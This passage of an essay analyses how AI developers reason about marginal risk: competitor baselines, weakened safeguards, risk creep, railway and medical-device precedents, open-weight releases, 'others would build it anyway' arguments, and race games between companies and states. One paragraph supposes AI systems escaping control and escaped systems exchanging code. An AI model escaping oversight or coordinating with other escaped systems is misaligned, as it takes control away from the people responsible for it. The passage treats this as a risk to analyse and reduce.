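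A post-AI baseline becomes more doubtful if it includes models that competitors have not released yet. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. Suppose companies A and B have not released their models, and the risk would be 6 percent whether one or both did. Each assumes the other will release, so each calculates that its own model adds no risk. Both then release, and the risk rises from zero to 6 percent.

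### The claim that weaker safeguards add nothing

In October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Some said they might weaken their safeguards if a competitor released a similar model with less protection. The usual justification is that weakening them would barely affect the total risk. Williams and colleagues divide this claim into three steps, and a company would have to complete all of them.

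The company must first determine that the competitor's model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. This is difficult even for its own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, it had not yet established whether the model needed them. The company may have only public statements about a competitor's model, and these can be incomplete, exaggerated, or based on tests that differ from the company's own.

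Next, the company must show that the competitor lacks equivalent safeguards. Competitors keep some of their safeguards secret, and outsiders who test the model may not notice others. Two companies can also get the same protection from different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to have no rigorous way of evaluating even their own safeguards.

Finally, the company must show that weakening its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. It has to decide what increase would be meaningful, which safeguards it could relax, and by how much.

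If a company had an 80 percent chance of getting each step right, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Errors could also make a company too cautious, but competitive pressure makes it more likely to overestimate the competitor's model and underestimate its protections, and both mistakes permit weaker safeguards.

Whether the third step is possible at all depends on the type of harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues give three conditions under which the total would stay the same, assuming that the two models are equally capable:

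- **Awareness:** bad actors know that the competitor's model would help them.
- **Low switching costs:** they can move to it with little trouble.
- **No complementary use:** having both models is no more useful to them than having one.

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely, and say that the list may be incomplete.

Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, and B has released a model that will give it. Sixty know about B's model and can run it. The other 40 use A's better-known product and give up when it refuses. If A removes its safeguards because B has none, 40 more people get help. A's safeguards were stopping these people even though B's model was available and a determined expert could have bypassed the safeguards.

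The third condition fails if the models have different strengths. One might be better at finding a weakness in a computer system and the other at writing the software to exploit it. An attacker with access to both could then carry out an attack that neither model makes possible alone.

### Risks that overlap and risks that add up

The expected-value calculation assumed that the dangers from A's and B's models were independent. More generally, if B is certain to release, A's model adds

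hA − (the chance that both models would cause a catastrophe)

With hA at 2 percent and hB at 6 percent, the second term is 0.12 percent if the dangers are independent, which gives the earlier figure of 1.9 points. If the dangers overlap fully, B's model would have caused a catastrophe whenever A's did, so the second term is the full 2 percent and A's model adds no risk.

Full overlap is plausible only if B's model is already available. If A releases six months before B, A's model is the only one of its kind for those six months. If A's danger is spread evenly over the two years, this lead adds about half a percentage point. Any danger from using the two models together would also add to the total. In the last row, that danger is 1 percent.

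| Relation between the two dangers | Total risk if A deploys | Added by A |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 7.9% | 1.9 points |
| Full overlap, B's model already available | 6.0% | 0 |
| Full overlap, but A releases six months earlier | 6.5% | 0.5 points |
| Full overlap, B's model already available, with a danger from combined use | 6.9% | 0.9 points |

The misuse risks from two models can overlap almost completely because an attacker usually needs only one model, but accident risks generally add up. Suppose B's chatbot has 10 million users and gives one in every 100,000 of them seriously harmful health advice, so that 100 people come to harm. If A also has 10 million users and lowers its standards to B's, another 100 people come to harm, because B's chatbot was not endangering A's users. But if A's new users would otherwise have used B's equally bad product, A has only moved the harm from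 one company to the other.

The risk of losing control adds up in much the same way, since each model is another chance for it to happen. Williams and colleagues consider a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a loss-of-control event. A second such model could roughly double the probability (to 1.99 percent if the two are independent). The probability could rise further if escaped systems interacted, for instance by exchanging code.

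The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* describes two biological laboratories, each with such poor security that it has a 1 percent chance every month of starting a pandemic. The post argues that learning about the second laboratory obviously doesn't make it acceptable to keep running the first. This is a good objection to using other people's recklessness as an excuse, but not to marginal risk correctly calculated. If the laboratories fail independently, each adds 0.99 percentage points a month to the risk from the other. That is almost as much as if it were the only one, so it would be a mistake to assume that the risks overlap much.

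However, some overlap between failures is likely. *marginal risk is bs* acknowledges in a footnote that developers use similar technology, so if one system turns out to be unsafe, the others probably will too. A second model then adds less risk than it would if failures were independent, because in many of the cases where it fails, the first has already failed. How much less depends on what causes the failures. A flaw in a training method that both companies use would create more overlap than a careless engineer at one of them.

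A commenter on the post showed that one developer's marginal contribution to risk can be small even when the total risk is very large. In the comment's example, each developer independently has an 80 percent chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 90 percent chance of doing so. With one developer, the risk is 72 percent. With two it is 86.4 percent, and with three 89.3 percent, so the third adds only 2.9 points. Any one of the three could truthfully say that its withdrawal would reduce the risk by only 2.9 points, yet if all three withdrew, the risk would fall by 89.3 points. Developers can use marginal figures to decide what to do if the others' conduct is fixed, but adding those figures together doesn't give the effect of an agreement among all of them.

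### How small increases compound

The baseline can also change from one release to the next. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 percent, and companies consider a release acceptable if it raises the current risk by no more than a tenth. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by the full tenth, every one of them is acceptable under this rule, but the yearly chance of a disaster rises to about 2.6 percent.

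| Release | Yearly risk afterwards | Increase over the latest baseline | Increase over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| Fifth | 1.61% | 10% | 61% |
| Tenth | 2.59% | 10% | 159% |

After ten successive increases of 10%, the risk has multiplied by about 2.6, although no company broke the rule. Each accepted increase becomes part of the baseline against which companies measure the next one. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" and adds that an irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. Williams and colleagues distinguish the gradual process from a sudden one, in which a single company abandons a safeguard and the rest quickly follow.

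Limiting each increase in percentage points, rather than as a share of the current risk, would slow the ratchet. In the table, the first release adds 0.10 points and the tenth adds 0.24, because each adds 10 percent of a growing risk. If the limit were 0.1 points per release, the risk after ten releases would be 2.0 percent, but it would still have no ceiling. A limit on the total would set one. If companies agreed never to exceed the original risk by more than half, the fifth release would break the limit.

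Developers can also pass a marginal test by dividing one large step into several small ones. A single model that raised the risk by 159 percent would fail the 10 percent test, but the ten models in the table each pass it and together raise the risk by the same amount. The risk also grows faster when there are more developers. If ten companies each raise it by 1 percent a month, the risk more than triples in a year.

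The example assumes that nothing lowers the risk between releases. But defenders repair software, and governments and hospitals prepare for attacks, sometimes with the help of the new models. If such work cut the risk by 5 percent after every release, ten releases would multiply it by about 1.55 instead of 2.6. A cut of slightly more than 9 percent each time would prevent any increase. The ratchet is therefore a reason to track the total risk, but it doesn't prove that the total is rising. A company that compares each model only with the latest baseline can't tell whether it is.

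### Relative standards on railways and in medicine

European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones. Their GAMAB principle (a French abbreviation for "globally at least as good") requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Because the principle permits no increase, the risk after ten successive replacements is no higher than it was at the start.

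A railway safety regulation from the European Union (2013) contains two further protections against a ratchet. A company may use an existing system as its baseline only if that system has proved acceptably safe in use, would still qualify for approval today, and operates under similar conditions. Companies may also set aside risks too small to justify more safety measures, but the sum of these risks must not exceed a defined proportion of the overall risk.

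If AI developers followed these rules, A could not cite B's careless release as a reason to lower its own safeguards, because B's model would first have to be acceptable itself. But developers would need to apply the rule to all models together, not just individually, because a new AI model often operates alongside those already in use, whereas a new signalling system usually replaces an old one. Ten models, each as safe as the first, could cause ten times as many accidents.

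The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses a comparison like the railway one. A developer can avoid independent outside evaluation by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code. According to the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers typically have the information needed to show this only for their own models. That makes it hard to use a competitor's model as the reference, even if that model is safe.

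American rules for medical devices show what can happen when the baseline is easier to meet. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can put a device on the market by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device, its predicate. The predicate may have reached the market in the same way. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) describes how small differences between devices and their predicates can add up over repeated clearances. It identifies this "predicate creep" as one cause of well-known failures such as metal-on-metal hip implants and surgical mesh. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded in 2011 that equivalence to a predicate was not enough to show that a device is safe and effective (RAPS, 2023).

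A study by Kadakia and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA* looked at 127 devices that had the most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021. For 44.1 percent of them, the manufacturer had relied on a predicate that also had a recall of that class, according to MedDeviceGuide's *FDA 510(k) Predicate Best Practices*. Some of those predicates may have been recalled only after the newer device was on sale, so the figure doesn't show that regulators ignored known faults. That possibility is still a weakness of relative baselines, because a fault in the reference may come to light only after other products have been judged against it.

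### Open models since 2024

If B offers a dangerous model through an API, A's reason for relaxing its own safeguards may be temporary, because B can still fix or withdraw the model. But if B publishes the weights, the model remains part of every later post-AI baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests. A developer using a post-AI baseline could therefore treat many capabilities as available to everyone within about a year after they first appear in a closed model.

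The same report describes marginal risk as one approach to decisions about open models, but calls it complex in practice because the effect of a release depends on what people later do with the model. It also warns that small increases in risk can compound even when each seems acceptable.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) sets out a version of the method for developers who publish weights. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote it with Z.AI, which develops the GLM models. The framework tells developers to compare an open model with existing tools and closed models, and to test what a well-resourced attacker could make it do after retraining. An attacker can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights, so comparing the open and closed models only as released would underestimate the risk the open one adds.

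Tse and colleagues recommend basing the amount of testing on how a model compares with the closed frontier. A model that exceeds the frontier needs the most intensive testing, with outside audits, while one well below it needs only simplified evaluation. This spares small developers much work that would probably change nothing. But the closed frontier is a post-AI baseline, with the weakness that Alaga and Chen describe. As the frontier advances, a model well below it in two years may be more dangerous than any model available now and still qualify for the lighter evaluation. To guard against this, Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative growth in capabilities has changed the appropriate threshold for release.

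It also encourages developers to consider how to release a model, not only whether to release it. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners for testing, then offered wider access and an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Each earlier stage let the company compare the model with what was already available before it published the weights, which it could not reverse.

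## The argument that someone else will do it anyway

A developer that measures its model against a world full of other models is already leaving out harm that others would do. The same thought can justify building a dangerous system in the first place. As a list of premises, the argument is:

1. Someone will build the system whatever we do.
2. Our abstaining would therefore change little.
3. Whoever took our place would be less careful.
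4. So we may build it, and perhaps we should.

The first two premises support only the claim that we may build it. The third supports the stronger claim that we should, but it is hard to reconcile with the second. If B's model would be far more dangerous than A's, it matters a great deal which of them builds it. A developer that uses this argument has to choose whether to claim that building the model makes no difference or that it improves the outcome. It must show that B's model would be much like its own to support the first claim, or worse than its own to support the second.

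The classic case comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, a newly qualified chemist in poor health, cannot find work, and his wife's job is putting a strain on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the older man replies that the laboratory will continue its work even if he refuses, and that the post would go to a contemporary with no scruples, who would probably pursue the research with more zeal. Under utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, George should accept. Williams doubted that this was the right answer.

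George knows what will happen if he refuses, because Williams stipulates it. A developer has to estimate it.

### How much a rival would replace

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if the decision-maker did not. It is rarely complete. A competitor's version may come later or be less capable, or fewer people may trust it.

Suppose A's model would harm its users over two years, and B would win those users only if A stayed out. B's substitute has an 80 percent chance of arriving. It would arrive six months late, so it would be available for 75 percent of the period, and it would attract 70 percent as many users. Each figure is high, but multiplied together they mean that B would replace only 42 percent of the use on average. If the two models are equally harmful to each user, A prevents more than half of the expected harm by abstaining. B's model would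 have to be about 2.4 times as harmful per user for A's abstaining to make no difference, and more harmful than that for A's release to reduce harm.

Refusing a job that someone else will take can also make a difference through its side effects. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who takes a job like George's because somebody else would do it anyway. If the scientist refuses, he can look for more useful research, while the other applicants probably don't choose their work by its usefulness. If he accepts, he raises the standing of weapons research among colleagues who respect him. Refusing on principle lowers it a little, which a rejected applicant would not do, and lets him campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. He could instead take the job and work as slowly as he dared, but he would have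 to deceive his employer for years, and the habit of deception might spread to the rest of his life.

Glover does not think side effects always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might still do more good by accepting the job. But a leading AI company is not obscure. Bernard Williams set aside the effect of George's example on other people because George had no public role, and that reason doesn't apply to a company whose competitors study its every release.

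Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, and then even fewer buy it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large general-purpose models, describes something similar in AI. A company that builds the most effective version of an ethically dubious model makes it easier for others to follow, and puts those that hold back at a competitive disadvantage. In that case, a competitor may be building its model partly because the first company did, and the first company cannot then claim that the competitor's project would have existed anyway.

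### Differences that seem too small to matter

Safety policies that let a company weaken its safeguards when a competitor is careless depend on the second premise. Williams and colleagues at GovAI report that Anthropic, in its 2025 policy, called the added risk "small". OpenAI wrote in its policy that such a competitor would limit how far OpenAI could reduce the risk.

A small share of a large harm can still be a serious harm. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each take one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the hundred plates. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Under Glover's "principle of divisibility", each bandit has done his fraction of the total harm,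 which is still one lunch.

Other harms have a sharp threshold, as elections do, so most single contributions change nothing. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shows why an act that will probably change nothing can still be worth doing. It uses an estimate that one voter in a large marginal state has about a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of deciding a US presidential election. If the better candidate's victory would benefit 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of voting is twice the average benefit to one American, minus whatever the voter gives up to vote. By the same reasoning, a developer with a one-in-a-thousand chance of tipping the whole industry towards caution has to multiply that chance by the value of the change before concluding that its restraint is pointless.

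People often answer the excuse with "What if everyone did that?" Glover doubts that this helps. David Lyons had argued that the answer depends on how fully one describes the act. If the act is described fully, the question becomes what would happen if every scientist took a weapons job that an equally able scientist would otherwise have taken. Nothing would be different, which is what the first scientist said. If the test leaves out what others will actually do, following it can be disastrous. For example, a country might disarm because it would be best if all countries did, and then be destroyed because no others had disarmed.

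Another reply appeals to fairness. Glover accepts that if eight people are pushing a car that six could move, someone who stops pushing wrongs the others, because they have to push harder. He sees no such wrong in not voting when one's party is certain to win, since that doesn't make voting more of a burden for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on Glover's essay, answers that unfairness may be bad even when it burdens nobody. Competing developers are more like the people pushing the car than the voters, since if A releases while B is holding back, B loses customers because of its restraint.

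### When each cause would be enough

A simple test of whether an act caused a harm is whether the harm would have happened without it. The test fails when each of several causes would have been enough on its own. Parfit imagines that X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and that either shot would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, so by this test neither caused his death. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, states the difficulty for people who judge acts by their results. They can condemn an act only if it makes a difference, and in such cases no single act does, though the acts together have a terrible result.

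Parfit still thinks it matters what difference an act makes, and that being replaceable can be a good reason to do something else. Suppose four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform, and a fifth is ready to step in if one leaves. One of the four should go and save ten other people elsewhere, because the miners will be rescued either way. But Parfit thinks it is a mistake to consider only the effects of single acts. An act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

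He then has to say who belongs to the set. His answer is the smallest group of people such that, if all of them had acted differently, the harm would not have happened. Two of his stories show what this rule does:

- X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Before it works, Y kills him painlessly. The man would have lived only if both had acted differently, so both act wrongly.
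- X poisons the man as before. Y knows this, and kills him painlessly only because that is the unavoidable side effect of saving someone else's life. If X had acted differently, the man would have lived. X alone is to blame, and Y does what he ought to do.

A developer that says others would do it anyway is comparing itself to Y in the version of Parfit's poisoning story where Y saves a life. It can honestly do so only if it would have held back had its rivals held back. If A would have released its model anyway, A and B are jointly responsible for any harm that either model alone would have been enough to cause. Parfit's stories leave out the possibility that A and B each release only because they expect the other to. Each would then see itself as the rescuer, and neither would admit to being the poisoner.

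Courts have faced the same problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, if two fires join and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, the law uniformly refuses to conclude that neither was a cause. One alternative to the "but for" test counts an event as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. The first fire, the dry timber and the wind were together enough to burn down the house, but the timber and wind alone were not, so the first fire is a cause. The same reasoning makes the second fire a cause. If one fire arrives earlier and burns the house down alone, only that fire is a cause, even if the other was on its way. A developer that releases a dangerous AI six months before its rival and causes a disaster in that time is like the person who lit the earlier fire.

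Asbestos cases raise a related problem of proof. Asbestos dust causes mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that usually appears decades after exposure. If several employers negligently exposed a worker to the dust, medicine cannot establish which exposure was responsible, so the worker cannot show that he would have stayed healthy if any particular employer had not exposed him. Each employer could then avoid liability by blaming the others. In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, stopped employers from escaping liability this way. Lord Bingham's question in that case, which the House of Lords repeated in *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), concerned a worker whom two employers had exposed in turn, both in breach of their duty to protect him.

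The courts responded by making employers liable for increasing the risk. In *Barker* the Lords made each employer pay only for its own share, but the same year Parliament made anyone who negligently and materially increased the risk of mesothelioma liable for the whole loss, as the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011) explains. The employer in that case had added only 18 percent to the asbestos that Enid Costello would have breathed from the general environment. It argued unsuccessfully that it should be liable only if it had more than doubled her exposure. Judges still divide the damages for some other diseases. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), the trial judge had made each of six employers pay in proportion to the risk it had added.

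If A's model raised the chance of a catastrophe from 6 to 7.9 percent, that would increase the risk by just under a third, well short of doubling it. Under a rule like the one for mesothelioma, A could not escape liability by blaming B. Such a rule would give A a reason to be careful beforehand, but courts use it to allocate a loss that has already happened. To choose the safer option, A would still have to work out whether B would do more damage in A's absence.

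### Clean hands

Suppose George checks every side effect and taking the job still comes out best. Bernard Williams thought this calculation would leave something out, because each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what other people do. Utilitarians hold George responsible for whatever he could have prevented, including the zeal of the man who would take the job if he refused. Williams called this "negative responsibility" and argued that a person who accepts it without limit can no longer treat his deepest commitments as his own. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* applies Williams's view to AI. According to the survey, it matters very much who builds a harmful model, even when a team defends building it by saying that others would build a worse one.

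Glover replies that keeping one's hands clean can be self-indulgent when other people suffer for it. He adds that we can admire someone who cannot bring himself to do a terrible thing and still think he should have done it. Strong moral feelings are also not always reliable. An atheist brought up to attend church, for example, may feel guilty for staying in bed on a Sunday.

Williams's argument is strongest for an individual engineer, who may have to live for decades with having built a weapon, and weaker for a company. If A could really halve the chance of a catastrophe by releasing its model, the people whose lives were at stake would have little reason to care about A's integrity. In another of Williams's cases, a traveller can save nineteen captives by shooting one, and Williams conceded that the captives quite properly have no interest in the traveller's integrity.

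### Safety-minded developers at the frontier

Anthropic makes the best-known version of the argument in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic acknowledges that AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and calls its decision to build it "a calculated bet". The company believes that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

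Holden Karnofsky, who had written about the AI deployment problem three years earlier, was working at Anthropic when Robert Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025. He thought humanity was handling the arrival of human-level AI about as badly as possible, but he argued for joining Anthropic because only a competitive frontier company can do certain things to reduce the risk. For example, it can try out safety methods on the most capable models and show its competitors that the methods are affordable.

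Critics answer that a careful company may join the careless ones rather than replace one of them. Suppose two careless developers would each have a 6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the careful company, A, would have a 2 percent chance, and the risks are independent.

| Who develops | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Two careless developers, without A | 11.6% |
| A takes the place of one of them | 7.9% |
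| A joins as a third | 13.4% |
| A joins, and faster racing raises the others' risk to 7% each | 15.2% |
| A joins, and its research lowers the others' risk to 4% each | 9.7% |

If A displaces nobody, its research and influence must reduce each rival's risk from 6 percent to about 5 percent just to offset the risk A adds. That may be achievable, but A needs evidence that it has made its rivals safer, and being more careful than they are is not such evidence.

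A company's good reputation can slow its rivals or add to the total effort. Williams and colleagues at GovAI mention that companies known for safety may earn a "trust premium" that attracts customers, partners and talented staff. If those people would otherwise have gone to B, A is slowing B down. But some researchers would never have worked for a careless company, and some customers would have waited. These researchers and customers add to the total effort, and the critics' case is largely about them.

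The two sides also disagree about why other companies are racing. Karnofsky rejects the view that every company would prefer to go slowly and hurries only for fear of being beaten. If he is right, and B would go at full speed with or without competition, A's arrival hardly speeds it up. But such a company is also less likely to adopt A's safety methods unless it gives up almost nothing by doing so, so this reply somewhat weakens the argument that A can influence other companies.

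Other critics want safety-minded people to work for an enforceable halt to frontier development, and think that a company that profits from the frontier will not push hard for one. In a 2026 essay, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that many safety advocates, including his company, had focused on transparency laws, chip export controls and data about AI's effects on jobs. He added, "These are not enough", but said that they had felt like all that was possible. This could be evidence that a place at the frontier gives a company little influence, or that nobody could have achieved more at the time, and the essay does not settle which.

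Money complicates this judgement. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith, who helped write the constitution, said he would try to stay in a financial position where he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, but acknowledged that some risk of distorted incentives remained. A commenter asked why he would take shares at all, when he might one day conclude that a model was unsafe to train further or deploy. Any developer can believe that it is the careful one, and the people who own shares in it have the most financial reason to believe this.

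### When rivals reason alike

Anthropic's bet starts from the condition "if powerful AI is coming regardless". Suppose two developers, A and B, both reason this way. Each proceeds because it predicts that the other will, and both predictions come true.

In some cases, ordinary game theory is enough to show the danger. In the opening example, A and B got 3 each if both held back and 2 each if both released, and a developer that held back alone got 1. If releasing alone is worth only 2.5, A does better to hold back whenever it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too. Two developers that each put that chance at 60 percent will both release and get 2 each, although they would both have held back and got 3 each if they had put it at 70 percent.

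The harder case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which releasing alone is worth 4. Releasing then earns A one point more whatever B does, so better forecasts don't help. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed a way out, which he called superrationality, in *Scientific American* in 1983. He argued that if the problem has a correct answer, equally rational players in identical positions will all find it, so they will either all hold back or all release. All holding back is better, so that must be the correct answer.

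Hofstadter tried this on twenty friends. Each chose once, by letter and without consulting the others, whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied to their pairings with all nineteen others. Two cooperators got 3 points each, two defectors got 1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator got 5 while the cooperator got nothing. Although the friends were intelligent and had all received the same letter, they did not choose alike, and fourteen defected while six cooperated. The defectors earned 43 points each and the cooperators 15, but all twenty would have earned 57 if everyone had cooperated.

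Philosophers disagree about whether a player should hold back even when the others would probably make the same choice. Under causal decision theory, A should consider only what its choice would cause. A's choice cannot change B's, so A should release. Under evidential decision theory, A should consider how well things would probably go given each choice. If B reasons as A does, A's holding back is good evidence that B is holding back too.

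The same split appears in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. You can take a closed box alone, or take both it and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box and usually get the million. Causal decision theorists take both, because their choice can't change what is already in the closed box. David Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma between two similar people is a Newcomb problem, because each player's choice serves as a prediction of the other's.

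With the payoffs above, A's expected results on the evidential view depend on the chance that B makes the same choice as A:

| Chance that B matches A | A holds back | A releases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 2.0 |

A should hold back if the chance of a match is above 75 percent. This requires less similarity than it may seem, because even two unrelated coin tosses match half the time. A better measure is c, the chance that B follows A's reasoning rather than deciding independently. A loses 1 point by holding back and gains 2 if B holds back, so A should hold back if 2c is more than 1, or c is above one half. In general, c has to exceed what A loses by holding back divided by what A gains if B does. In Parfit's version of the dilemma, a prisoner who stays silent adds two years to his own sentence, and his partner's silence saves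 him ten, so c need only exceed one fifth.

More rivals can make the condition much stricter. Suppose A faces four rivals, each with an independent 80 percent chance of sharing its reasoning. Any rival that doesn't share it will release, and one release would spoil the benefit of restraint. The chance that all four share A's reasoning is only 41 percent, so A would release, even though it would hold back against just one such rival.

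Causal theorists have a well-known objection to this reasoning. Suppose smoking were harmless, but a gene caused both cancer and a taste for smoking. Giving up cigarettes would be evidence that one lacks the gene, but it would protect nobody from cancer. Evidential theorists often reply that smokers who have noticed the craving already have evidence of the gene, and learn nothing more from smoking. But by the same reasoning, if A's board has already noticed that it is inclined to release, it has most of the evidence it will get about B's inclination, and changing its mind at the last minute may tell it little more. For A's choice to be evidence about B's, the correlation has to lie in how the two companies reach their final decisions, including any last-minute changes of mind. Companies with similar models and staff could still differ in this, for instance because one is short of money.

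The July 2026 petition, about how no company could slow down alone, is some evidence that people at AI companies reason alike. But a developer that relies on this cannot easily also claim that its replacement would be reckless. If the replacement is reckless by temperament, its choice has little to do with the developer's, so correlation between their choices gives the developer no reason to hold back. If the replacement is going ahead because it thinks the developer will, it is much more like the developer than the argument for taking its place assumes.

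Correlation between the two sides' decisions matters most when neither can see what the other is doing. Parfit observed that in the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, each side might have to decide on secret weapons research before learning what the other had chosen, but could see what the other deployed and respond to it. The same is true of AI developers, whose training runs are easier to hide than their releases.

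## How one developer's choice changes the rival's

Developer B can see whether A has released its model and adjust its own plans. The expected-value calculation took as given B's probability of releasing if A releases and if A withholds, but these probabilities depend on what B would gain by releasing in each case.

Developer A makes the fixed-rival assumption when it assumes that its own choice won't change what developer B does. This is sometimes correct, because some rivals have the same best choice whatever A does, and others learn of A's choice too late to respond. But it is a mistake to assume this by default, and the direction of the error depends on which game the two developers are playing.

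### Three games that people confuse

The table gives A's payoffs in three games. B's are the same with the roles reversed.

| Game | Both hold back | Only A releases | Only B releases | Both release | A's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Release in either case |
| Assurance game | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 | Do the same as B |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Do the opposite of B |

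The first two rows use the payoffs from the opening example. In the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, each developer wants to hold back if the other does, but not alone. In chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash. For AI developers, the crash would be a disaster that becomes likely once both models are in use.

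Whether "they will do it anyway" is an argument for releasing depends on the game. Suppose A learns that B will almost certainly release. In the prisoner's dilemma this changes nothing, since A would release anyway. In the assurance game it gives A a reason to release too, because A then gets 2 instead of 1. In chicken it gives A a reason to hold back, because A then gets 1 instead of 0. If A is unsure what B will do, it needs to be two-thirds confident that B will hold back before doing so itself in the assurance game, as calculated earlier. In chicken, A should hold back when B is less than 50 percent likely to hold back.

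A's best choice also depends on the game when A moves first and B sees what A did. In the prisoner's dilemma, B releases no matter what A does, so A should release. In the assurance game, B copies A, so A gets 3 by holding back and 2 by releasing. In chicken, B does the opposite of A, so A gets 4 by releasing and 1 by holding back. A company that announces it will go ahead at any cost may be trying to win a game of chicken. This is dangerous if its rival makes the same announcement at the same time.

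These responses determine whether A's release changes the probability that B releases. In the prisoner's dilemma, B is equally likely to release whether or not A does, so the fixed-rival assumption is correct. In the assurance game, A's release makes B more likely to release. In chicken, it makes B less likely to release, and a developer needs this displacement to argue that its own release lowers the total risk.

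In the earlier expected-value example, a developer could make a large mistake by assuming that its choice won't affect what B does. If its release would spur B on, the developer would underestimate the benefit of withholding by more than a third. If its release would displace B's, the developer would choose the more dangerous option.

Developers' public statements are weak evidence about which game they are in. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, recall that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was open to advocating a pause if every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Preferring a joint pause to a joint race is consistent with all three games. A developer is in an assurance game only if it would still hold back once it was sure the others would, and a developer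 in a prisoner's dilemma has a reason to claim that it would do so.

### Whether racing makes opponents race

Much of the debate concerns states, usually the United States and China. Advocates of racing expect that the first state to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at all cognitive work, could dominate every other state. They fear that an authoritarian government would use this power to entrench itself. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) represent this view as a prisoner's dilemma and then change the payoffs in three steps. They intend only the order of the payoffs to matter.

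| Step | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Count the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The payoff when both sides race falls because haste increases several dangers, including loss of control over AI, misuse by the winner, preventive war and nuclear instability. Safety research also loses much of its value when nobody can stop after a bad test result without falling behind. The payoff for racing alone falls because domination may require a very large lead, and opponents can shrink a lead by stealing or copying models, or by sabotage. The payoff for joint restraint rises because states could then work together on safety and enforce common rules.

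The game becomes an assurance game only at the last step, in the final row. In the row above, a state still never does worse by racing than by holding back, whatever its opponent does. The conclusion therefore depends on the gains from cooperation, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't estimate how likely states are to cooperate enough. They also set aside the possibility that a joint disaster would be much worse than losing the race. If it were, and a state's best outcome were still to race while the other held back, the game would be chicken.

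They then argue that when a state races, its opponent becomes more likely to race too. Racing can convince the opponent that it must also race to avoid being dominated, or that mutual restraint is impossible even when it is not. They thought in 2025 that no true race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many frontier models were open. A state that raced because it assumed a race was inevitable might therefore start one.

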